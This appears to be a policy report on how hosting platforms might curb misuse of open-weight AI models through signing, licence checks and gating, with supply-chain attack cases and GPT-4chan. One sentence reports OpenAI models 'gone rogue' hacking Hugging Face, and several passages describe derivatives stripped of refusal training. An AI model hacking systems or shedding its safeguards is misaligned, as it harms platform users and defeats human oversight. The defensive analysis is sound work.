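# How code and model hosting platforms can limit misuse of open-source AI: signing, licence checks and download friction

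## How open models are distributed and where a platform can intervene

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its weights, the numbers produced by training, are public. People mostly get these models from hosting platforms, where users publish and download code, models or datasets. Hugging Face is the main platform for models. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the main platform for code, including much of the software that loads and runs AI models. Smaller platforms serve more specialised groups. Civitai, for example, focuses on image-generation models and the versions that hobbyists fine-tune.

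Many people call all of these models "open-source AI", though most don't fully qualify. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that developers usually release the weights but withhold the training code and data. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025 in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, and found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Platforms therefore have less information about training data, one of their few clues to what a model might do.

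Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, who share over 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's announcement that it has agreed to buy the company. In August 2023 the platform had a little over 300,000 models (Gorwa and Veale, 2024, *Moderating Model Marketplaces*). GitHub is bigger, with more than 225 million users by July 2026, according to Microsoft figures cited in 极客公园's *不写代码的人，正在涌入GitHub* (2026), a Chinese article on the site's newcomers. heise's *GitHub* gives 630 million projects as of October 2025, with 230 new repositories every minute. Developers pushed code to the site 17.9 billion times in the 2026 reporting year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined (Constantin, 2026, *GitHub Universe*).

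GitHub takes in 230 new repositories a minute, or about 330,000 a day. Hugging Face's catalogue grew from 1.88 million models in Longpre and colleagues' data to more than 3 million about a year later, or roughly 3,000 a day. Human reviewers can't look at everything, so a platform has to automate its checks or limit them to a small part of the catalogue.

Downloads are concentrated in relatively few models, which makes interventions easier to target than the totals suggest. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most popular models of each week over five years, 2,875 different models in all, and found that they accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. About a million models with fewer than 200 downloads each made up only 2.4%. Careful review of a few thousand popular models would therefore cover about half of what people download. It would still miss a good deal of harm, since a model tuned to produce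 sexual images of a particular person can do damage with only one user.

That example involves sexual deepfakes, one of the main misuses at issue. Sexual deepfakes, or nonconsensual intimate imagery, are sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Attackers can also use language models to find flaws in software and write tools that exploit them. Fraudsters use text and voice models to produce convincing messages in bulk or to imitate someone the victim trusts. Gorwa and Veale argue that such models are harder to govern than ordinary user posts because they are tools as well as content. One abusive image distresses the people who see it, but someone can connect a model to an automated system that spreads its output across the internet.

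### What a model repository contains

A repository is one project's page and files on a hosting platform. Most of the data in a model repository is the weights, often several gigabytes of numbers. A small configuration file records how to arrange them, with details such as how many layers the model has and how wide each layer is. Some repositories also include code that the user's machine runs to load a model with an unusual design.

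Visitors to a model's page read its model card, a text file in which the developer describes the model's abilities, limits and risks. The developer also enters a licence label, which names the model's licence, in a block of machine-readable metadata at the top of the file. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 85.0% named a licence, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy.

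A reviewer who opens a suspicious script on GitHub can usually work out that it steals passwords, but nobody can tell what a model does by reading its weights. Someone has to run the model, and the test covers only the prompts that the tester thought of. Gorwa and Veale add that a generative model can reproduce passages of its training data, or piece together facts about a person from scattered sources, without any outward sign in the file. The platform may find out only after many people have started using the model.

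Programmers use code and model repositories together. Hugging Face publishes a free software library called Transformers, which lets a programmer fetch a model from the platform by naming its repository in a line of code. So the downloader is often a program, whose owner may never have opened the model card.

### One model's route to a user

Llama 3.2 1B Instruct is a small chat model from Meta with about a billion weights. Meta uploads the weights, the configuration and the model card to a repository under its own account on Hugging Face. At this stage the platform deals with a known company and original files.

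Someone who wants a model that answers legal questions, or talks like a character in a novel, can download Meta's weights and fine-tune them, which means training them further on a few thousand examples. The result is called a derivative model. People fine-tune on their own computer or a rented one, where the platform can't see it. The platform is involved again when they upload the new weights to a new repository, usually also on Hugging Face. Some people make derivatives specifically to remove the original's training to refuse harmful requests.

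Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so an exact file comparison would not link a fine-tuned model to its parent. The platform relies largely on uploaders to declare the parent model in the metadata, and many do not. Longpre and colleagues had to pay trained annotators to fill in such details, including which models derive from which.

The next step is repackaging. A billion weights at two bytes each take up about two gigabytes. A repackager can round every weight to four bits, which shrinks the file to about half a gigabyte and lets the model run on a phone or a cheap laptop, with some loss of quality. The repackager converts the file to the format a particular application expects and publishes it in another repository. One such copy, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-q4f16_1-MLC (the "q4" marks the four-bit rounding), was among the ten most-downloaded models of its year in Longpre and colleagues'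 data.

These intermediaries now reach more people than many original developers do. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models, had the largest share of downloads at 16.4%, followed by the Chinese developer DeepSeek at 9.6%. Download counts are a rough measure of use because some software automatically fetches old models during testing. To allow for this, Longpre and colleagues counted one download per user per day and left older models out of this comparison.

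In the last step, installation, a user picks a model from a list in a desktop application such as LM Studio, which downloads the repackaged file from Hugging Face. Ollama, a similar program, has its own registry for weights, while its source code is on GitHub. Either way, the user can start chatting with the model without seeing Meta's page, model card or licence. If Hugging Face then took down Meta's repository, the derivative, the repackaged copy and the file on the user's disk would remain.

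### Four points at which a platform can act

A platform can require the most from an uploader at the point of upload. It has the file, the account that sent it and whatever the uploader has declared. It can scan the file for malicious code, refuse a repository that has no licence label, or require a signature, a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a given key or account vouched for the file. It cannot determine the model's purpose from the weights, and a model fine-tuned to detect hate speech may look much like one fine-tuned to produce it.

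Once a repository is online, the platform decides how easily people find it. Hugging Face has a page of trending models, and any platform with a search function chooses what the search returns. A platform can leave a repository out of search results and recommendations while keeping it available to people who have the address. This reduces casual discovery but has little effect on people who follow a link from a forum or a video.

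A platform can require users to log in, fill out a form, accept terms or wait for someone's approval before they download a model. This is called gating. It affects everyone who downloads the model, including honest programmers whose scripts used to fetch it unattended and now need credentials.

Removal usually follows a complaint. The platform deletes the repository or blocks access to it, which stops new downloads from that address but does not affect copies already downloaded. A downloaded model runs without an internet connection and sends nothing back to the platform, and its owner can copy it, change it, or upload it elsewhere under another name. Chae and colleagues observe that companies that keep a model on their own servers can monitor how people use it, but developers who release the weights often have no practical way to monitor or correct later use. Speed therefore matters, because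 a removal after a week does not affect anyone who downloaded the model during that week.

### Running a model on the platform's own servers

Visitors can also use many models without downloading them. On Hugging Face, a developer can put a model behind a web page, which the company calls a Space. The visitor types a prompt into the browser, and a machine in a data centre runs the model and sends back the answer but not the weights.

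Running a demo on its own servers gives the platform some control that it lacks over downloads. Because prompts and outputs pass through those servers, the platform can filter them, limit how many requests one account makes, or switch the demo off for everyone at once. The drawback is that people can use a demo without a powerful computer or any knowledge of how to install a model. Eight of the eleven model platforms that Gorwa and Veale compared in November 2023 let users run models in some similar way, but GitHub did not.

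Gorwa and Veale describe a case that Hugging Face faced in the summer of 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned the open language model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He used the result, GPT-4chan, to run a bot that posted on the board more than 30,000 times. He then released a video about the bot and uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where anyone could download it or try it in the browser. When a graduate student gave the demo four harmless tweets as prompts, it responded to one with a racial slur and to another with an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

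Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, offered to keep the model up if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the browser demo and one-click deployment. Those changes would have kept out curious visitors with no technical skill, but a competent troll could still have downloaded the weights. The staff eventually blocked all access, although one user objected that "a model is a tool" and might serve research as well as harassment. The block did not affect copies downloaded in the first days, and it could not have prevented the 30,000 posts, because Kilcher had run the bot before he published the model.

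### Malicious files and misused models

Arguments about the safety of hosting platforms often mix up two risks that need different defences. A malicious file harms the person who downloads it. Some older weight formats can carry code that runs as soon as the user loads the model, so an attacker can publish a seemingly useful model that takes over the user's machine. A newer format, safetensors, stores only the weights and a description of them, though the repository around it may still contain scripts. An attacker might also replace a good file with a bad one by taking over the developer's account or breaking into the platform. According to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, OpenAI models "gone rogue" hacked Hugging Face about a month before the sale was announced in September 2026.

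A misused model harms someone other than its user. The file matches the uploader's description, loads cleanly, and does what the user wants, which may be to write phishing messages or create a fake nude image of a classmate from a photograph. GPT-4chan was one such model, and it contained nothing a malware scanner would be designed to flag.

In practice, the two risks differ in the downloader's attitude. Someone who might receive a malicious file has reason to cooperate with the platform and will heed a warning, check a signature or choose another repository. Someone who means to misuse a model will ignore the warning and lie on any form that asks about intended use. The victim of that misuse may never have visited the platform and cannot stay safe by being careful about downloads. Proof that a file came from Meta protects a downloader against a forgery, but it does not stop someone from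 downloading the genuine model and using it against somebody else.

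## How a model is signed and what the signature proves

Anyone can open an account on a hosting platform and upload a file called Llama. People who download it can see which account it came from and the name on the latest change, but the uploader can fake that name. Hugging Face's documentation page *Signing commits with GPG* gives the example of a user who enters Elon Musk's name and email address in git, the program that records changes to a repository. GitHub will then link the user's change to Musk's profile.

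Even when the name is correct, nothing on Kaggle or Hugging Face shows that an uploaded model matches the one its developers meant to train, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues point out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025). An intruder could have altered the weights on the developers' machines or later on the platform's servers.

Engineers from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer worked with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry-backed body for open-source software security, to build a free tool that lets developers sign models and users check the signatures. The tool uses Sigstore, a free service for signing software. Google (2025) says the aim is to let users verify that a model is exactly the one its developers created. In June 2025 OpenSSF turned the tool's signature format into a specification called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

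### Hashes and keys

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which programs usually display as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. No one knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

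A hash alone doesn't protect against an attacker who can change the hash too. If a platform shows a model's hash next to the download button, someone who breaks in can replace both the weights and the hash. Careful programmers keep their own record of the hash from an earlier download. But Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, points out that a match with that record shows only that the file hasn't changed since the earlier download, which may already have been the wrong file.

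Signing uses a pair of linked numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. A program uses the private key to calculate a signature for a particular piece of data, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data. Publishing the public key is safe because nobody can use it to make new signatures.

### From files to a signature

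Suppose Meta wanted to sign Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, and the repository held only two files, the weights and the configuration. The signing tool would first hash each file. It can split a very large file into pieces so that a computer can hash several at once.

Next, the tool writes a manifest, which lists the path and hash of every file, and signs it with the private key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that this one signature covers the whole model, including any dataset or tokenizer (the file that tells the program how to split text into units) that comes with it. Developers could sign each file separately, but *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), a guide from the software company Red Hat, warns that people could then mix files from different versions, and each file would pass its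 own check even though the developer never meant them to work together.

The tool saves the manifest and signature in a small separate file, normally called model.sig, along with the public key or certificate needed to check them. The developer uploads this file beside the model. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a group of technology companies, recommends the OMS format. Its guidance, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), supports using a separate file because building signatures into models would mean adapting an ever-growing number of file formats.

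A user who downloads the model runs the same tool to verify it. The user has to specify the expected signer, either by supplying a public key or certificate or by naming an account. According to the tool's documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool first tests whether the signature is valid for the manifest. It then hashes the files on the user's disk and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. CoSAI advises users to verify the model straight after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory.

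### One changed byte

Suppose that an intruder changes one of the roughly two billion bytes in Llama's weight file. A user downloads the model and verifies it. The signature is still valid, because the intruder changed neither the manifest nor the signature. The tool then hashes the weight file, finds that the result differs from the hash in the manifest, and stops with an error. The configuration file still matches, but the tool rejects the whole model if any file doesn't match.

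Red Hat's guide shows a similar failure with a real model, IBM's Granite 3.2 2B. The reader signs the model, verifies it successfully, then deletes the configuration file and verifies it again. The second check fails with the message "Signature mismatch", which is slightly misleading because the signature is intact but the files no longer match it.

The intruder could try to hide the changed byte by putting the new hash in the manifest. The files would then match the manifest, but Meta's signature would no longer be valid for it, and the intruder can't make a new one without Meta's private key. The intruder could instead sign the altered manifest with a different key. The signature would then be valid and the hashes would match, so the tool would reject the forgery only if the user had told it to require Meta's signature.

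An even simpler trick is to delete the signature file, which works if neither the user nor the platform requires a signature.

### Long-lived keys and Sigstore

A developer can create one pair of keys and use it for years. This needs no outside service and works on a network with no internet connection. But the developer has to keep the private key safe all that time, and users need a reliable way to get the public key. A thief who copies the private key can sign anything in the developer's name until users learn to reject that key. The developer may not notice, because nothing records the thief's signatures.

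Sigstore replaces the long-lived key with a login. To sign a model, a developer logs in through a browser with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and the account provider sends back a short-lived token that confirms the login. The signing tool creates a new pair of keys, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the public key to the account. The tool signs the manifest and then deletes the private key so it can't be stolen later. Automated training jobs can also sign, using the job's identity instead of a person's.

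Someone who downloads the model a year later needs evidence that the developer signed it while the certificate was valid. Sigstore provides this through a transparency log, a public record of signatures. New entries go at the end, and nobody can alter or remove old ones without detection. The tool saves proof of the log entry in the signature file, so users can verify the model long after the certificate has expired.

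The log also helps developers catch impostors. If an employee secretly signs a model in the company's name, the signature appears in the log, according to *Taming the Wild West of ML*, Sigstore's announcement of the tool. Someone has to monitor the log to notice it, and Sigstore's documentation tells signers to check for their own identity. In October 2025, the project was still developing software to do this for them.

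Sigstore therefore saves developers from guarding a key, but everyone has to trust more organisations. An attacker who takes over a developer's GitHub account can sign as that developer. Users also depend on Sigstore to issue certificates correctly. *No, not RSA-2048*, published by the software security company Chainguard on 3 December 2026, describes a flaw in this process through which an attacker with one stolen login token could have kept forging signatures indefinitely.

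The flaw was that Sigstore accepted an unusual public key for which one fixed signature is valid for every file. An attacker could use the stolen token to get a certificate for the key and obtain a timestamp for the signature within the ten minutes. That signature and its genuine timestamp would then work for files the attacker made years later. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes that day.

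### A safety-stripped model with a valid signature

A hobbyist could download Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, modify it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and publish the result. Any signature from Meta would fail on the new weights, so the hobbyist would leave it out and sign the model through Sigstore with a personal GitHub account. If a user then told the verification tool to expect that account, verification would succeed, because the signature is valid, the hashes match and the signer is the expected one.

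The tool has worked correctly, because the user has received exactly what the hobbyist published. CoSAI's guidance is that people who fine-tune or compress a model should sign the new version themselves, with no exception for versions without safety training. Yannic Kilcher could have signed GPT-4chan in the same way, and anyone who downloaded it could have confirmed that it was the model he had published.

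A valid signature proves that someone who controlled a particular key or account vouched for these files, and that the files haven't changed since. It doesn't prove that the model is safe, that a given use is lawful, or that the description on the model's page is honest. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It also places deepfakes and the generation of malware and phishing messages outside the scope of its work.

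CoSAI wants developers to sign statements about a model as well as the model's files. For example, a developer could sign a statement that the model reached a certain score on a safety test, or that its training followed a certain process. The signature would prove who made the statement and prevent anyone else from altering it, but the statement could still be false. CoSAI answers that users who discover a false statement can stop trusting that developer. This might deter a company with a reputation to protect, but it would do little against someone who can open a new account under another name.

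A signature could help a developer show that somebody else altered a harmful model, but if nobody altered it, the signature is evidence that the developer released it. The guidance therefore goes too far when it says that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability".

As proof of origin, a signature only identifies the account that signed. The user still has to find out whether that account belongs to Meta, and the signature doesn't show that the account's owner controlled it when the model was signed.

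Attackers exploited this weakness in December 2024, when they compromised Ultralytics, a widely used Python package for computer vision. Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026) reports that the project's automated release process produced the first malicious versions, which carried valid attestations (signed statements about where a file came from). The attackers uploaded later versions with a stolen password-like token, and those had no attestations. Signing did not stop the attack, but this difference let investigators work out which route each file had taken.

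Even honest repackaging changes a model's weight file, so a signature from Meta would fail on every repackaged copy. The repackager can add a new signature, but that shows only who made the copy, not that it started as Meta's model or that the repackager changed nothing else. CoSAI proposes linking each new signature to the signatures of the models the copy was built from, which would give users a history to check. For now the OMS tool signs only the files, though its developers plan to add signed histories. Until then, the many people who download repackaged copies can't use these signatures to confirm where the model came from.

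### Who signs models now

Nvidia has the most complete programme. It has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, since March 2025, according to Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Each signed model's page has a "Signed" badge, and users can download the signature and check it themselves. The signature on Nvidia's version of Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, proves that Nvidia published those files, but users have to trust Nvidia that they match Meta's originals.

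Nvidia signs models with its own certificate and tells users to download the public certificate from NGC. Someone who took control of NGC could replace both the models and the certificate, and the forged models would then pass a new user's signature check. A user who had saved the genuine certificate earlier would notice the change.

IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore. Users check that the signature came from a particular IBM email address, which IBM's login service confirms. IBM's user instructions, *Signature verification*, still call the feature experimental and warn that it may change.

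Kaggle, Google's platform for data scientists, has tried to spare developers the extra work of signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the author uploads a model as usual and Kaggle signs it automatically through Sigstore, using the author's Kaggle identity. Kaggle then verifies the signature and shows the result on the page. The case study lists Kaggle among the platforms that have adopted OMS but calls the work there an experiment. It is unclear whether ordinary Kaggle users see these signatures today.

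Signing at upload also protects less than signing after training. The signature would show what the author's account sent to Kaggle, but an insider could have altered the model before then. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication.

Hugging Face does not appear to display or verify OMS signatures. As of July 2026, the security menu beside its *Malware Scanning* page listed signed changes, trusted publishers and several kinds of scanning, but not model signing. In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean, a contributor to the signing project, wrote that Hugging Face had no feature for signing the models it receives and that the project planned to approach the company about one. Developers can still upload a signature file with their model, and users can verify it on their own computers.

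Two existing features on Hugging Face are easy to confuse with model signing. The platform puts a "Verified" badge on a change to a repository if the author signed it with GPG, an older signing program, and registered the matching public key. The badge helps visitors see who made the change, but it isn't copied with the weights to other sites. Since June 2026, developers have also been able to let automated jobs on GitHub or GitLab upload models without a stored password, according to Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). This makes upload rights harder to steal but gives downloaders nothing to verify.

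The lack of support matters because intruders broke into Hugging Face in 2026. If a developer signs a model before uploading it, users who check the signature can detect whether an intruder has swapped the weights on the platform's servers. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, a company that signs all of its own models will own the main platform that lacks the feature.

Companies that don't want to rely on staff remembering to check signatures can automate the check. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents an add-on that does this in Kubernetes, a system many companies use to run software across groups of servers. An administrator labels the programs that need a verified model and specifies the expected signer. If verification fails, the program doesn't start. The add-on was an early test version when Sigstore announced it, and it protects only the company that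 installs it. Someone who wants to run a safety-stripped model at home can leave out the add-on or name the stripped model's maker as the expected signer.

### The time it takes to hash a large model

Verification takes time because the tool has to read every byte of the model. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte language model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on a workstation's main processor, depending on the method. At the slowest rate, the 131-gigabyte version of Llama 3.1 in Nvidia's catalogue would take between six and seven minutes.

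This delay is small for someone who has just downloaded a model, since GPT2-XL would take more than 11 minutes to download over a 100-megabit connection. It is more of a burden for a company that wants to check its models every time it loads them. Gan and Ghodsi recommend these repeated checks because insiders can alter a model after the download, and they cite an intern who sabotaged AI models at ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

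Sentry moves the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that usually runs the model. Standard hashing methods combine each block of a file with the result from the blocks before it, so they must process the blocks in order. Sentry cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many of them at the same time. It then builds a Merkle tree, combining the hashes in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until a single hash represents the whole model.

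The fastest version hashes the weights in place in the GPU's memory. It was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU, with the largest gain on GPT2-XL, and it needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory for that model. A simpler version, which first copies the weights into one continuous block, needed 8.6 gigabytes of extra memory. Signing the finished hash added about 9 milliseconds.

Sentry can also record a separate hash for each layer of a model. Fine-tuning only some layers leaves the hashes of the others unchanged, so a platform could use those hashes to link a derivative to its parent even if the uploader hadn't declared the connection. This would miss derivatives in which every layer had changed, including most repackaged copies.

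Users of the OMS tool would probably gain less than the largest speedups reported for Sentry. Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry with a basic setup that hashes a model from start to finish on the main processor, while OMS can already divide large files and hash the parts in parallel. Sentry works only on Nvidia GPUs. The largest model they timed was GPT2-XL, and the Llama 3.1 files in Nvidia's catalogue are about 15 times its size.

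## Requiring uploaders to sign

Few developers sign their work unless a platform requires it. Packages are bundles of reusable code, and registries are the platforms that host them. Maven Central, the main registry for the Java programming language, has required signatures since 2005. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared Maven Central with three platforms that let developers choose whether to sign.

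PyPI, the main registry for Python, accepted signatures made with PGP, an old signing system. In March 2018 it removed the prompts that encouraged them, and in May 2023 it dropped the feature. Docker Hub distributes container images, which are programs bundled with everything they need to run, and its software includes a signing tool. Hugging Face let developers sign individual changes to a repository but had no stated policy on whether they should.

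The researchers couldn't assign developers to platforms at random, so they compared platforms whose rules already differed. They took packages with at least five versions between 2015 and 2023 and checked the signatures. They also looked for shifts in the signing rate within six months of a new policy or a well-known attack. The results for 2023 were:

| Platform | Rule on signing | Share signed | Share of signatures that were valid |
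|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Optional, then dropped in May | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Optional, no stated policy | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Developers on Hugging Face signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million changes. Only 296 of those signatures passed the platform's own check, or about one for every 6,800 changes.

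Maven Central's rule seems to have made nearly everyone sign, but multiplying its two figures shows that only about 71% of its files had a signature that a user could verify. Nearly all the failures came from expired, missing or faulty keys. Among the files whose key had expired, developers had signed 16.8% after the expiry date, so those signatures were never valid, but Maven Central published the files anyway. The 71% is slightly low because it excludes signatures that were valid when made but whose keys later expired. All of Docker Hub's signatures were valid, partly because its tool can't upload a bad one.

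PyPI's signing rate fell after it removed the prompts. Docker Hub's rose after a September 2019 redesign that showed visitors more about where each image came from. A break-in at Docker Hub in April 2019 meant more than 100,000 users had to secure their accounts, but it had no detectable effect on the signing rate. Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that platforms control the strongest incentive to sign, and they recommend that other registries copy Maven Central's rule.

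This evidence may not fully carry over to models. Maven Central's rule was already ten years old when the data begin, so they don't show how developers reacted when it was introduced. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also found that Hugging Face has much faster turnover than traditional registries. A rule there would keep applying to new models whose developers had no signing routine, and the first signature appears to be the hard one. Only 0.07% of all changes on Hugging Face were signed, compared with 15.1% in repositories with an earlier signed change. Part of that gap must reflect differences between developers, since those willing to sign once are more likely to sign again.

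### Newer rules on npm and PyPI

Since then, the big registries have mostly tightened login requirements instead of requiring signatures. According to GitHub's *Enhanced 2FA experience for your npm account*, npm, its JavaScript registry, made two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) compulsory in 2022 for maintainers of the 100 most-used packages, then the top 500. Maintainers of packages with more than a million weekly downloads or 500 dependent packages were next. PyPI says it began requiring two-factor authentication on 1 January 2024.

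npm has gone further since a series of attacks with stolen upload tokens. It withdrew its oldest type of token in late 2025. Under GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), tokens that skip the second login step can no longer change an account's settings, and from about January 2027 they won't be able to publish directly either. A maintainer will have to approve each release with a second factor or use trusted publishing, in which the registry recognises a project's automated release job and gives it a short-lived credential. PyPI introduced trusted publishing in 2023, and RubyGems, npm, NuGet and crates.io have since adopted it, as Holterhoff (2026), in *Modern Software Registries are a Trust Service*, recounts.

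These rules make signing easy but don't require it. On PyPI, projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub upload tool now produce signed attestations by default, according to Sigstore. PyPI checks each attestation at upload and rejects any that fail, because PyPI (2024) had found that nobody could verify many of the old PGP signatures. In 2025, 17% of uploads included an attestation, according to PyPI (2025). That is a far larger share than had PGP signatures in 2023, which suggests that a good default can raise the number of signatures as well as their quality.

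Signing is less common when measured by package instead of by upload. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found attestations on the latest version of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages on crates.io, npm, PyPI and RubyGems, depending on the registry. The share is higher among active projects. Among npm packages with regular releases, *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found signed records of origin for 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of a roughly random sample. Signing individual code changes remains rare on GitHub. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found that 9.65% of the changes people pushed themselves were correctly signed.

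### Accepting any key

A platform could require signatures at three levels of strictness. The least strict would accept a valid signature from any key, without checking who owns the key.

Requiring uploaders to sign would mainly stop someone who had stolen a developer's password but not the signing key, provided that the platform kept a record of which key the developer normally used. It would not deter someone publishing a safety-stripped model, because that person can generate a key in seconds and use a new one for every upload.

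Requiring uploaders to sign does little harm to their privacy. A pseudonymous developer can build a reputation under one key for years without giving a name, and a developer in a sanctioned country can create a key without an account with a foreign login provider. The burden is looking after the key, and Maven Central's failure rate suggests that many small projects would do it badly.

### Requiring a verified account

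A stricter rule would tie each signature to an account that the uploader has proved they control, as Sigstore does with Google, GitHub and Microsoft logins. This would deter spammers and casual troublemakers and let a platform find everything a banned account had signed. Two-factor login would also make accounts harder to steal.

A malicious uploader can open a new account, and a more capable one can hijack someone else's release process. In May 2026, attackers got code into the automated release job of TanStack, a set of popular JavaScript tools, and published 84 malicious files with valid attestations. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for secure software builds, explains that the attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and release job, which the attackers controlled. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had published through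 the projects' own trusted publishers.

A platform could try to spot impostors by flagging any package whose signing identity changes. Santos-Grueiro replayed such a rule on packages with at least two releases signed through Sigstore, and it flagged 75.8% of them. Most of these alarms were harmless, because the certificate also includes the branch or version of the code that the signing job ran from, which can change from one release to the next. Ignoring that detail cut the share to 13.9%.

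Account checks also turn away honest people. PyPI blocked Outlook and Hotmail addresses, which many ordinary people use, and lifted the block only after adopting a narrower check that rejects disposable addresses. That check still excludes anyone who uses a disposable address for privacy.

Sigstore's permanent log includes the signer's email address or account name, so one signature from the wrong account could permanently reveal a pseudonymous contributor's identity. Its three login providers are American companies bound by US sanctions. If a provider closed a developer's account, the developer could lose the ability to sign, even if the hosting platform would still accept the model.

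For small projects, the burden is mostly the time it takes. *npm to Implement Staged Publishing After Turbulent Shift Off Classic Tokens* (Gooding, 2026) reports that npm disrupted maintainers' work when it withdrew its old tokens. In a Hacker News discussion of that article (*NPM to implement staged publishing after turbulent shift off classic tokens*), a developer who had worked on PyPI's version of trusted publishing called the removal of ordinary credentials "extremely aggressive". A company can assign someone to rebuild its release process, but a volunteer may stop publishing updates.

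### Requiring a verified legal identity

The strictest version would require the platform or a contractor to check a passport or company registration before anyone could publish. This is the only version likely to deter people who know they are breaking the law. Someone who has tuned an image model to produce nude pictures of a classmate would hesitate to upload it if they had to show a passport first.

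A signing requirement would do less against people who are breaking no law or don't mind being identified. Yannic Kilcher, for example, released GPT-4chan under his own name. Determined criminals could use stolen documents or pay someone with a clean record to upload for them.

Holterhoff describes how the attacker behind the backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, spent years making useful contributions under the name Jia Tan, became a maintainer, and then signed the compromised release himself. A passport check would have been one more obstacle, but anyone able to pay for years of work could probably have got past it.

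The burden would fall heavily on people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A developer in a repressive country might fine-tune a model to answer questions about events that the government censors. Even if the platform never displayed the developer's name, it would hold a record that a court could demand or an intruder could steal. Intruders broke into Hugging Face in 2026. If a platform had a passport on file for someone from a sanctioned country, it might have to refuse an upload that it would have accepted without knowing the author's nationality. Informal projects often have no legal entity, so one volunteer would have to take personal responsibility for everyone's work.

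Some of these developers would presumably publish elsewhere. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access without a supervised alternative pushes activity into places where nobody can see it, and that poorer countries suffer most because they depend on adapting other people's models. Its evidence includes chip smuggling and employees' use of forbidden chatbots. Neither involves identity checks on uploaders, so these examples make it plausible that developers would move elsewhere but don't show how many would.

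A narrower check would keep much of the benefit. OpenSSF describes a model platform on which only authorised people can sign for an organisation. Such a platform could verify that an account belongs to Meta and stop anyone else from signing as Meta, without asking hobbyists for identity documents.

### Signed statements of parentage

The linked signatures that CoSAI proposes could connect a derivative to its parent. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The signing tool could write a statement containing the hashes of Meta's original and the new model, along with a description of the change, and the hobbyist would sign it. The platform could then check Meta's signature on the original and the hobbyist's on the statement, and link the two models. A repackager who compressed the hobbyist's version would add another statement. If someone later found a serious fault in Meta's original,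 the platform could list every declared descendant.

Standards for this are at an early stage. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a paper on the gap between signed models and the compressed copies people use, cites an August draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force for signed records that cover a model from training data to output.

An uploader could sign a false statement about which model an upload was made from. If the upload is a compressed copy, a sceptic could check the statement by repeating the compression with the same software and settings, which would usually produce the same file. Repeating a fine-tuning run is much harder, because it needs the training data and the exact setup, which hobbyists rarely publish in full.

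Even ordinary software is difficult to check this way. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from public information. After allowing for differences that don't affect the code, they found that between 53% and 87% of the completed rebuilds matched the published package, depending on the registry. The main obstacle was finding the right version of the source.

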